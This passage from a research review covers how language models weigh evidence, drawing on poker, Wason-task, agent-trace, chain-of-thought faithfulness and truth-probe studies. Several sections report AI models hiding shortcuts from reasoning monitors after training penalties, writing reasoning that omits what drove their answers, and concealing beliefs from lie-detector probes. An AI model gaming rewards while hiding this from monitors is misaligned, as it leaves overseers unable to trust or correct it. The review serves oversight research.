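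Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently, keeping 34 to 61% of the steered effect compared with 29% of the effect from an ordinary record. Most of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to all the earlier text, which might explain the difference. But it was the only model of this kind that the researchers could steer, and it is newer than the other two.

Copying activations from the end of a long record into a short one also failed to transfer the long record's weight. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record was still worth only about two tosses after the copy, while the long record was worth 21. This matters for AI agents that compress their own history to save space, because an agent may make the same prediction from its notes as from the full history but respond quite differently to the next piece of evidence.

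### What coins leave out

A model learns nothing in training about the particular coin described in a prompt, so the experiments measure how firmly it holds a belief formed from the context, not how firmly it holds stored knowledge such as the name of a capital. Li and colleagues did not test beliefs set by fine-tuning or editing a model's weights. They suggest training two models to make the same prediction, one on examples and one directly on the target probability, to see whether they revise it at the same rate. Challenge tests on implanted facts examine a similar question but do not give the result as a number of observations.

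A government notice and a forum post about a new capital also aren't interchangeable the way coin tosses are. To give a real belief a weight, a researcher would first have to choose a unit of evidence and justify treating each item as equally strong and independent. The formula also assumes that the old belief is worth the same number of items however many have been shown. That assumption fails when one reason for dismissing all the documents makes the belief level off, because the measured weight then grows with the number of documents.

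*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses biological findings to check a model's consistency in two ways, neither of which requires knowing how much weight the evidence should get. The first check moves one strong piece of evidence to different places in an otherwise identical context, which should not affect the final probability. The second pairs a supporting finding with a copy that reverses the direction of the effect. The changes in log odds that the two findings produce separately should add up to the change they produce together. As with Imran and colleagues' consistency test, a model can pass both checks while giving all evidence too little weight.

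### Updates in poker and other games

Some poker bets are much stronger evidence of a player's cards than others. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama-3.1-70B during two-player games what its opponent might be holding. They compared 1,084 of its answers with two calculations, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions.

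The model's beliefs changed three to six times as much as they should have, and these changes were almost uncorrelated with the changes the evidence warranted (a correlation of about 0.06). Its beliefs were slightly closer to the calculation that left out the opponent's actions than to the one that included them. It gave the weakest hands a total probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. A large change in belief therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has responded to the evidence.

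In other games, updating can worsen over time. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models, including Llama 3.1 70B, in repeated two-player games, a word game with a hidden impostor, and an enlarged version of Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker in which each player gets one card). They inferred the models' beliefs from stated answers and from probes of the models' activations.

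In one version of the repeated games, the opponent was one of two types, each with fixed habits. If the first type plays action A 80% of the time and the second plays it 40% of the time, each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, in round 12 just as in round 2. The researchers read Llama's beliefs from its activations and found that early updates were about the right size but later ones were too small. The correlation with the warranted updates also declined. Across the models, it fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the repeated games and by the third turn in the other two.

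As a model becomes surer of the opponent's type, each action should change the probability by less but still multiply the odds by the same factor, so growing confidence does not justify the smaller updates. A test that stopped after a few rounds would have missed the problem.

The two poker studies may be consistent, even though Ilanyan and Jain found changes that were too large and Sobotka and colleagues found updates that were too small. Sobotka and colleagues measured size by the slope of the actual updates against the warranted ones, and random changes contribute little to a slope. If Ilanyan and Jain's figures describe the typical spread of the changes, a correlation of 0.06 and changes three to six times too large would give a slope of only about 0.2 to 0.4. A low slope can therefore mean that a model changes its beliefs very little, or that it changes them a lot for reasons unrelated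 to the evidence.

### The effect of the model's own earlier answer

In an ordinary conversation, the model's first answer is still in the context when contrary evidence arrives. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of leaving it there. The researchers asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy. In half the conditions the first answer stayed visible, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". They calculated confidence from the probability the model gave each option.

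Most of the detailed results are for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time with its first answer visible and 32.5% with it hidden. Showing the first answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although it added no new information about the city. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the model switched 39.2% of the time with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar effect in people.

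The model also gave contradictory advice too much weight. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice reduced its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule warrants, while supporting advice had roughly the right effect. For example, a model that is 80% sure of its answer should fall to 63% if an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. A drop 2.6 times as large would take it to about 36%, and it would switch answers.

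The model usually switched its answer even when the adviser who disagreed was right only half the time on two-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. It tended to keep its answer only if its initial confidence was above about 77%. When the model could see its first answer, opposing advice still had about twice the warranted effect, even after the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing that answer. A model can therefore look stubborn overall while overreacting to each contradiction.

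Copying the earlier answer does not explain the bias. When the researchers replaced the model's correct first answers to very easy questions with wrong ones, the model changed them 74.5% of the time. The bias depended more on whose answer the prompt said it was. When the prompt attributed the answer to another model of similar size, the bias vanished, and the model switched at similar rates whether the answer was visible (33.2%) or hidden (31.3%). Good reasoning would suggest nearly the opposite, since another model's answer could add information, while the model's own answer mostly repeats what it already had.

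GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck more closely to answers they could see, but all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. To separate the two biases in a newer model, a researcher would need to present the same evidence both with the first answer visible and with it hidden, and measure the effects of supporting and opposing evidence separately. Li and colleagues' formula would not be enough, because it uses a single slope, S, for both kinds of evidence.

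## Reading the model's written reasoning

A model's written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, is the one place where its reinterpretation of an input may appear explicitly. In its reasoning, for example, Gemini 3 classed a newsletter about current events as fiction. A trace is the full record of an agent's run, with its reasoning, tool calls and results in order.

### Turning a trace into a graph

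In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García and colleagues turned the traces of scientific agents into data that a program can search. They labelled the steps of each trace as follows:

- A hypothesis is a candidate answer or explanation that the agent could still revise.
- A test is any action that seeks information bearing on a hypothesis or judgement.
- Evidence is whatever a tool returns.
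- A judgement interprets the evidence instead of just repeating it.
- A commitment is a conclusion that the agent refuses to revise, although the evidence does not yet fully support it.

They then linked steps that depend on one another. For example, one kind of link connects a judgement to a hypothesis it contradicts, and another, called an update, runs from a hypothesis to its revised version.

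One of their agents had to identify a molecule from its spectra, which are measurements that reveal how its atoms are arranged. The agent guessed a molecule with an isopropyl group and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed six hydrogen atoms at a position where the real spectrum showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. The two graphs below show that run and an invented one in which the agent updates.

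- **No update:** hypothesis (isopropyl ester) → test (simulate its spectrum) → evidence (six hydrogens, not three) → judgement (contradicts the hypothesis) → commitment (isopropyl ester)
- **Update:** hypothesis (isopropyl ester) → test (simulate its spectrum) → evidence (six hydrogens, not three) → judgement (contradicts the hypothesis) → revised hypothesis (a molecule with three hydrogens there) → test (simulate its spectrum)

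A program that looked only for a contradiction would treat these runs alike, so Ríos-García's group searched for contradictions with no revised or alternative hypothesis after them. The agent's excuse was that "Simulations are approximations and can have errors". This auxiliary assumption plays the same role as forgery in the Gemini conversations. It is a poor excuse here because the molecule's structure determines the number of hydrogens, and even a rough simulation should get that number right.

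### What the coded traces contained

The agents completed more than 25,000 runs in eight domains, including identifying molecules, working out hidden electrical circuits and operating an atomic force microscope. They ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and newer models have since superseded all three. Each model worked in two scaffolds. The researchers coded only 626 traces, all from the scaffold called ReAct, in which the agent writes its reasoning between tool calls.

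In 68% of traces, the agent collected evidence that it never used. It never revised a hypothesis in 71% of traces, and it revised one after evidence had refuted it in only 26%. The table shows these patterns by model, along with the contradictions that agents left unresolved.

| Pattern found in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected but never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
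| No hypothesis revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left without a revision | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude left evidence unused most often, but also revised its hypotheses most often. It tended to make more tool calls than the other models, which gave it more chances to leave a result unused. The 68% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents ignore contradictory input. In one of the flagged traces, an agent received a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but kept guessing structures without consulting the list. The agent was careless, but the list did not contradict anything it believed.

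A trace with no revision can also be harmless, since an agent whose first guess was right has nothing to revise. The last row comes closest to counting immunised responses, and its rates are much lower than the headline rates. But a low rate in that row can result from too little testing. GPT-OSS left a hypothesis untested in 72% of its traces, so it may have met few contradictions.

The choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation between runs and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%, so better software around the model is unlikely to fix the problem. The researchers also started agents partway through an earlier successful run. One or two successful steps were enough to help in routine workflows, but on problems that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

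### A model as the labeller

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, labelled the traces. Two experts first refined its instructions on a set of 50 traces. Three experts then reviewed a sample of 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels and links. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time.

Those percentages are less impressive than they sound, because reviewers who accept nearly every label will usually agree even if each one picks out errors at random. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.067, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. So the experts agreed that most of the labels were right but hardly agreed on which were wrong. The statistic Ríos-García's group prefers, which adjusts for such lopsided ratings, was 0.853. Links were harder to judge than steps. One reviewer accepted 87.1% of the links, while another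 accepted 99.8%.

Missing links are a bigger worry for the main results. The labelling model was instructed to leave out anything it was uncertain about. When it leaves out a link from a piece of evidence, that evidence looks unused, and when it leaves out an update, the belief looks fixed. Both errors make agents look less responsive than they were, and a reviewer checking the links on a graph can easily overlook a missing one.

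*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) applied a similar set of labels to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The agents had to work out which crystal structures a simulator favours for a family of compounds, and why. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its labelled steps on tests and none on explicitly updating a belief. The researchers then gave the agent a register in which each hypothesis has a probability that only new evidence can change. The agent could declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below.

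With the register, evidence led directly to a recorded change of belief 78% of the time. One plausible explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and the agent's revised version of it fell from 0.58 to 0.18. However, each condition had only three runs, and the planning agent may have changed its mind without writing it down. The register makes updates visible but doesn't ensure that they are the right size. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up refuted. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that either those hypotheses deserved their high starting values or the agent never tested them severely.

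### Evidence that the agent never looks for

An agent can avoid contradictions by choosing tests that its hypothesis is likely to pass. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this habit in 1960 by showing people the numbers 2-4-6 and asking them to find the rule they followed. People could propose other triples and learn whether each one fit the rule. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers going up by two". Proposing 8-10-12 gets a yes, which doesn't refute the guess. Proposing 1-2-3 also gets a yes, because the real rule was any three increasing numbers, and this does refute the guess.

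Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models the same kind of puzzle with many different rules. Every starting triple fitted at least four rules, and a model had 45 turns to state its current guess and test a new triple. The researchers converted each guess into a short program to check whether the model's next test fitted it. They then divided the number of tests that did not fit the model's guess by the number that did. A low ratio indicates confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for what one already believes.

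They tested eleven models, counting three Qwen models twice because those were tested both with and without written reasoning. All favoured tests that their guess allowed, with between 0.14 and 0.72 disallowed tests for each allowed one. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. Wason had seen a similar pattern in people, with an average ratio of 1.79 for participants whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the others.

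Written reasoning did not make the Qwen models more self-critical. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen models changed in the same way. A long chain of thought therefore does not show that a model has looked for evidence against its own hypothesis.

Two remedies that psychologists developed for people also helped models. In the first, the model takes a property of its last triple and constructs a new triple that is opposite in that respect. In the second, it looks for two rules, called DAX and MED, where MED covers every triple that DAX excludes. A triple that breaks the original rule then counts as an example of MED rather than a failure. These instructions raised average success from 42% to 56% among models that reasoned in writing. Results were mixed for models without written reasoning,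 and the two-rule version cut Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 10%.

Jhaveri and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen models on tests that the models had proposed under the first instruction, so that they would behave this way unprompted. The habit carried over to a different puzzle, finding out which objects switch on a machine, though prompting for that puzzle directly worked better. It may also have carried over to mathematics. When the researchers told the 8-billion-parameter model that an answer was wrong and let it try again up to five times, it solved 60% of one set of competition problems, compared with 33% before fine-tuning. The larger model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

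Psychologists pointed out a weakness in this ratio decades ago. A test that fits the guess can still refute it if the real rule is narrower. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1-3-5 fits the guess but breaks the rule. This matters less for the broad rules that Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used, but in real research nobody knows in advance whether the truth is broader or narrower than the hypothesis. It is safer to ask whether a test could have come out differently if the hypothesis were false, as Gogleva and colleagues did with their simulated organisms. Searching a trace for unrepaired contradictions isn't enough, because an agent won't produce any if it runs only tests that can't contradict its hypothesis.

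### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Researchers who code a trace assume that the written steps helped produce the answer. Sometimes the steps clearly did, as when Li and colleagues' coin-tossing models miscounted the heads in their reasoning and nearly always gave answers that followed from the miscount. At other times, a model omits the factor that decided its answer. A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects what drove the answer.

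Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) uses hints to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. If a model answers B to a multiple-choice question but switches to C when the researchers add a hint pointing to C, the hint probably caused the switch, since nothing else changed. A faithful chain of thought should then mention the hint, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

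In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

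Models acknowledged hints least often (35.5% of the time) when the hint appealed to consistency with an answer they had supposedly given before. This matters for detecting immunised responses because Kumaran and colleagues found that a model can keep an answer just because the prompt presents it as the model's own. If models acknowledge that influence as rarely, they will usually defend the answer on other grounds in their written reasoning.

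A final answer reveals even less than the reasoning behind it. A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that users would see. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can mention a hint without saying that the hint affected its answer. More careful methods also give different results from one another. Young classified acknowledgements in the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, agreement between some of the methods was barely above chance.

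A model's view of an input may also affect whether its written reasoning mentions that input. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If models treat contradictory documents similarly, they will write about the documents they resist and rarely mention those they accept. Traces would then be better at revealing reframing than at confirming an update.

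Hint tests also miss immunised responses, because they start from an input that changed the answer, and an immunised response involves an input that should have changed the answer but did not. The hidden influence is then the model's stored knowledge, which a researcher cannot delete from the prompt. Editing the evidence comes closer to testing for this influence. When Zhang and Li's agents kept the old answer after such an edit, they usually mentioned no conflict.

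### When training teaches silence

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Some attempts score well through a shortcut, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of solving the problem. If the grader deducts points when the chain of thought mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

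*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. References to shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives a fuller account and adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. Taken at face value, the figures mean that for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and that the number of silent shortcuts rose from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that this growing problem had shrunk by more than half.

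Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the amount of talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

The same thing could happen with reframing. After the reports about Gemini 3, a developer might reasonably want a model to stop calling real news fictional. If the developer penalised phrases like "fictional scenario" in the reasoning, the model might learn to accept the news, or it might keep treating the news as fiction without writing that down. Its traces would look equally good either way. A fair test would have to measure something the penalty did not apply to, such as whether the model relies on the news in a later task.

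Developers can lose this source of evidence without penalising it on purpose. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this can happen, including when the reasoning accidentally leaks into the grading and when models reason internally instead of in text. Another is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so habits it learns from having its answers graded can spread to the reasoning.

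Written reasoning already seems to be getting less useful for monitoring in recent models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning supports monitoring. According to a passage from OpenAI's report in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the reasoning contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. Astra can also complete far more tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves less text in which a reframing could appear. Google has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it considers the reasoning still legible and informative.

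Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Outside researchers often cannot read it, because developers may withhold the raw text to stop competitors from training on it. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified third parties access, since otherwise only the developer can check its own claims about how faithful the reasoning is.

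### A stated reframing and a silent trace

If a travel assistant writes that a notice about Equatorial Guinea's new capital "appears to be fictional", it has evidently registered the notice rather than ignored it. The sentence also identifies the auxiliary assumption a researcher should test, that the notice is fictional. It does not show that this assumption is unreasonable, and it does not show what the assistant will answer, because Gemini could dismiss search results as simulated and still answer correctly from them.

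The sentence might also be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway. To check, a researcher can delete the sentence, or replace it with one that accepts the notice, and let the model continue. If the answer changes, the written reframing was helping to maintain the old belief, and if it doesn't, something else was probably responsible.

A trace that never questions the notice is harder to interpret, because the model could have accepted the notice, overlooked it, or dismissed it without writing so. Such a trace is stronger evidence against reframing if the model usually writes down the reframings it makes. Suppose reframing causes half of the cases in which a model keeps its old answer, and the model never mentions a reframing it did not make. If the model states 90% of its reframings, a silent trace lowers the probability of reframing from 50% to 9%, but if it states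 only 40%, the probability falls only to 37.5%. The 90% and 40% rates are close to the highest and lowest that Young measured for hints, but nobody has yet measured the rate for reframing.

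## Reading what the model represents as true

A model can accept a document in its answer, never question it in its written reasoning, and still not treat it as true. Researchers also look for evidence in the model's activations, using a truth probe trained to tell true statements from false ones.

### Building and calibrating a truth probe

To build a probe, researchers collect simple statements whose truth nobody disputes, half of them true and half false. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last token, at one layer. This gives a vector h of several thousand numbers for each statement. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds a matching list of weights, w, and a constant, b, for the formula:

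P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w·h + b

The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The method sets the weights so that the raw score s is higher for true statements than for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers often call a "truth direction" or "factuality direction".

A probe can have thousands of weights and fit its training statements by accident, so researchers test it on new ones. A stricter test uses a subject the probe wasn't trained on, for example training on the locations of cities and testing on Spanish translations. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Researchers usually train probes at many layers and keep one that does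 well on these tests.

Raw scores are hard to compare across models and prompts because a change of format can shift all of them at once. Calibration removes the shift. If F is the average raw score of known false statements and T is the average for known true ones, then:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

After calibration, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. If F is −4 and T is 6, a statement with a raw score of −1 gets a calibrated score of 0.3. If a new prompt lowers every raw score by 2, the calibrated score stays at 0.3 as long as the researchers remeasure F and T under that prompt.

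Suppose the travel assistant reads the notice about Equatorial Guinea's new capital and answers "Ciudad de la Paz". A researcher could place the statement "The capital of Equatorial Guinea is Ciudad de la Paz" after the notice and read its calibrated score. If the score rises from 0.1 without the notice to 0.9 with it, the assistant has probably accepted the notice. If the score stays near 0.1, the assistant may only be repeating the notice without representing it as true. As a control, the researcher could present the same text as a page from a novel. The score should then stay low, whatever the assistant answers about the story.

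A researcher can't tell from a low score whether the model ignored the notice or reframed it, since the new statement would look false in both cases. To tell which happened, the researcher also needs to read how the model classifies the notice.

### Fifteen historical personas

Role-play is a good test of truth probes because a model in character outputs claims it would otherwise contradict. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Ada Lovelace, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler. Each persona came with 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. They trained the probe on 800 true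 and 800 false statements of ordinary fact.

The researchers induced the personas in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character, the period and the limits of what the character knows
- up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never name the character
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
- Open Character Training, which teaches the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones and then trains it on descriptions of itself as the character

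For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful material on a narrow subject makes it behave badly on other subjects too. They produced it by training their main model, Llama 3.3 70B, on bad medical advice.

The models took on the personas convincingly. When the researchers asked Llama for its name, birthplace and occupation, it answered in character every time with the system prompt and 98% of the time after fine-tuning. To see how committed it was to a persona's beliefs, they placed a false claim in the model's own earlier turn, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and counted how often it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked a related question and counted how often the answer was consistent with the claim. The table shows the results for Llama.

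| Training | Shift in calibrated probe score | Claims defended | Related answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona's answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on a persona's answers therefore changed what the model said far more than what the probe measured. When challenged on true statements that the persona would have accepted, the fine-tuned models defended them 65% of the time, so they were not simply giving in to any challenge. They often withdrew a false claim while staying in character.

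The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The probe shift for emergent misalignment covers only false claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while its behavioural figures cover 13 kinds of claim. The shift for Open Character Training is measured relative to matched falsehoods that the persona would have rejected. At a deeper layer, this shift was +0.20.

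Sturgeon and colleagues also compared emergent misalignment with ordinary character training on the same amount of data, using Ada Lovelace as the character. With about 7,000 examples, the probe score shifted by 0.44 for emergent misalignment and 0.17 for character training. With 4,000, the shifts were 0.18 and −0.03. A smaller Qwen model showed almost no difference at 4,000 examples. The amount of training does not explain the difference, at least on the larger model, but the two kinds of training were tested on different falsehoods.

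A model can defend a claim without representing it as true. The misaligned models defended false claims of every kind, including simple errors about geography, for which Llama's probe scores had barely moved (+0.01). This looks more like a general reluctance to back down from falsehoods than a change of belief about each subject. A challenge test alone would not distinguish between the two.

### Why the protection gap is not a change of belief

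The persona study also reports a "protection gap" of +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, which seems to contradict a shift of only +0.05. The gap is a difference between two changes:

protection gap = change for falsehoods the persona believed − change for falsehoods the persona would have rejected

The gap between the score changes for believed and rejected falsehoods can be large even if the scores of believed falsehoods stay the same, as long as those of rejected ones fall. At one middle layer, persona fine-tuning changed the score of believed falsehoods by −0.07 and that of rejected falsehoods by −1.67, a gap of 1.60. Role-play lowered the scores of every kind of statement, including true ones, but lowered those of the persona's own beliefs least.

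The two figures also seem to be in different units. The +0.05 is on the calibrated scale, where 1 is the full distance from false to true, while the +0.93 appears to be in raw scores. With calibrated scores and a probe retrained on the fine-tuned models, the gap at the same layer was −0.03. System prompts produced a similar raw gap, +0.86, without changing the weights. The persona therefore affected how falsehoods scored relative to one another, but did not move the claims it believes far towards the true end.

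### When the factuality direction reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and supplied each answer in turn, reading the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then compared the score of the correct answer, a⁺, with that of the incorrect one, a⁻, and added up the differences over all the questions q:

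margin = Σ [s(q, a⁺) − s(q, a⁻)]

A positive margin means that correct answers score higher overall. A negative margin means that the order has reversed.

In a first experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the prompt showed two questions answered wrongly. This was enough for the probe to reverse its usual order and score wrong answers to other questions as more factual than right ones. The probe may have learned to detect the answer that suited the situation, which in ordinary use is also the true answer. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, always labelling the answers by whether they were actually true.

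The improved probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin for questions about the conversation's topic went from positive to negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's answers changed in a similar way after the chakra conversation, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on questions about that topic but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The chakra case is stronger evidence because the right answer to a question about a model's consciousness is open to dispute.

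Most of the conversations were scripts that Gemma had not written, but replaying them still reversed the scores. A conversation that Gemma took part in had a similar effect. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. When the researchers extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the scores moved partway back. Such rapid changes fit role-play better than a lasting change in the model's knowledge.

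Stories changed the probe scores much less than the conversations did. In these tests, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contained one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the scores for related questions. A story about a language model gaining consciousness changed them more, perhaps because the character shared the model's name. The model apparently kept facts about the story separate from facts about the world when the prompt marked the story as fiction. If it treated a genuine document as fiction, the probe scores might also change little.

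These results make the test proposed for the travel assistant harder to interpret, because a high score for the new capital could mean either that the assistant has accepted the notice or that it has taken on a role in which the notice is true. Repeating the test after an exchange that ends the role, as with the self-criticism, would help distinguish the two.

### What else a probe may detect

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy alone cannot show that a probe has found a representation of truth. Researchers have to train and test probes on settled facts, which have other things in common. For example, they are usually easy to check online, and most Westerners believe them. A probe that detected one of these properties would do just as well on the test. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that classified common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated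 sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may also partly track plausibility. After fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the personas believed had an average calibrated score of 0.43. Training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started near 0.38, well above the simple falsehoods that define 0. They did rule out the narrower explanation that the probe was just detecting what the persona would say. A second probe, trained to separate the persona's beliefs from the falsehoods it would have rejected, was 95% accurate, but its direction had almost nothing in common with the truth direction.

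A more thorough check separates truth from the features that usually accompany it. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using 15 personas that reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a Party member from the novel *1984* and an astronomer who believes that the sun orbits the Earth. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the personas and half from the ordinary assistant, and tested whether probes scored the assistant's true answers above the personas' false ones.

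At first, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the persona's prompt. The researchers then placed both answers under the persona's prompt, where the true answer is out of character. They also tested compliance with instructions directly, by prompting for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The model's answer is either "(13)", which is right but in the wrong format, or "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The table gives the AUROC of several probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

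| What the probe learned from | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the persona's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
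| Chat statements plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Most existing probes had evidently learned to detect obedience to the prompt along with truth. The researchers' own probe, in the last row, avoids this because its training includes cases where the prompt requires a false answer. Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since they designed the training for that purpose. But it also did best on the personas, which were not in its training data. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

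The first row is relevant to the persona study, which also applied a probe trained on plain text to chats with the same Llama model. When Sturgeon and colleagues tested their probe in chat format, it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.92 at a deep layer but did no better than chance at the middle layers. Von Klinski and colleagues probably took their probe from a middle layer, which may explain its poor results. The persona study's deep-layer results are therefore more reliable than its middle-layer ones. However, its evidence that probe scores predict behaviour comes from a middle layer, where the persona models defended about 7% of statements with low scores and 27% of those with high scores.

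A probe may also respond to whether the model is sticking to its answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a question was right, then applied it unchanged to later answers. When the user simply asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose for 79 of 80 questions. The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model switched to it. In this model, a higher score after a contradictory input could therefore occur whether or not the model updated. The pattern may not be general, since it did not hold on new questions in four other models.

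Probes also do worse on models that have learned to conceal what they believe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested two activation probes on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Both probes were much less accurate on these models than on models prompted to lie. Reading the models' written reasoning worked better, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm the hidden beliefs.

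### Reconciling the persona and conversation studies

In both the persona study and the conversation study, the context changed the scores of statements related to it more favourably than those of comparable falsehoods or general facts. The persona study found small shifts, while the conversation study found complete reversals.

The persona study placed the statements in the user's turn, and a model need not endorse what a user writes, whereas the conversation study used the model's own answers. This difference is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant change in their results when they moved the statements to the model's turn.

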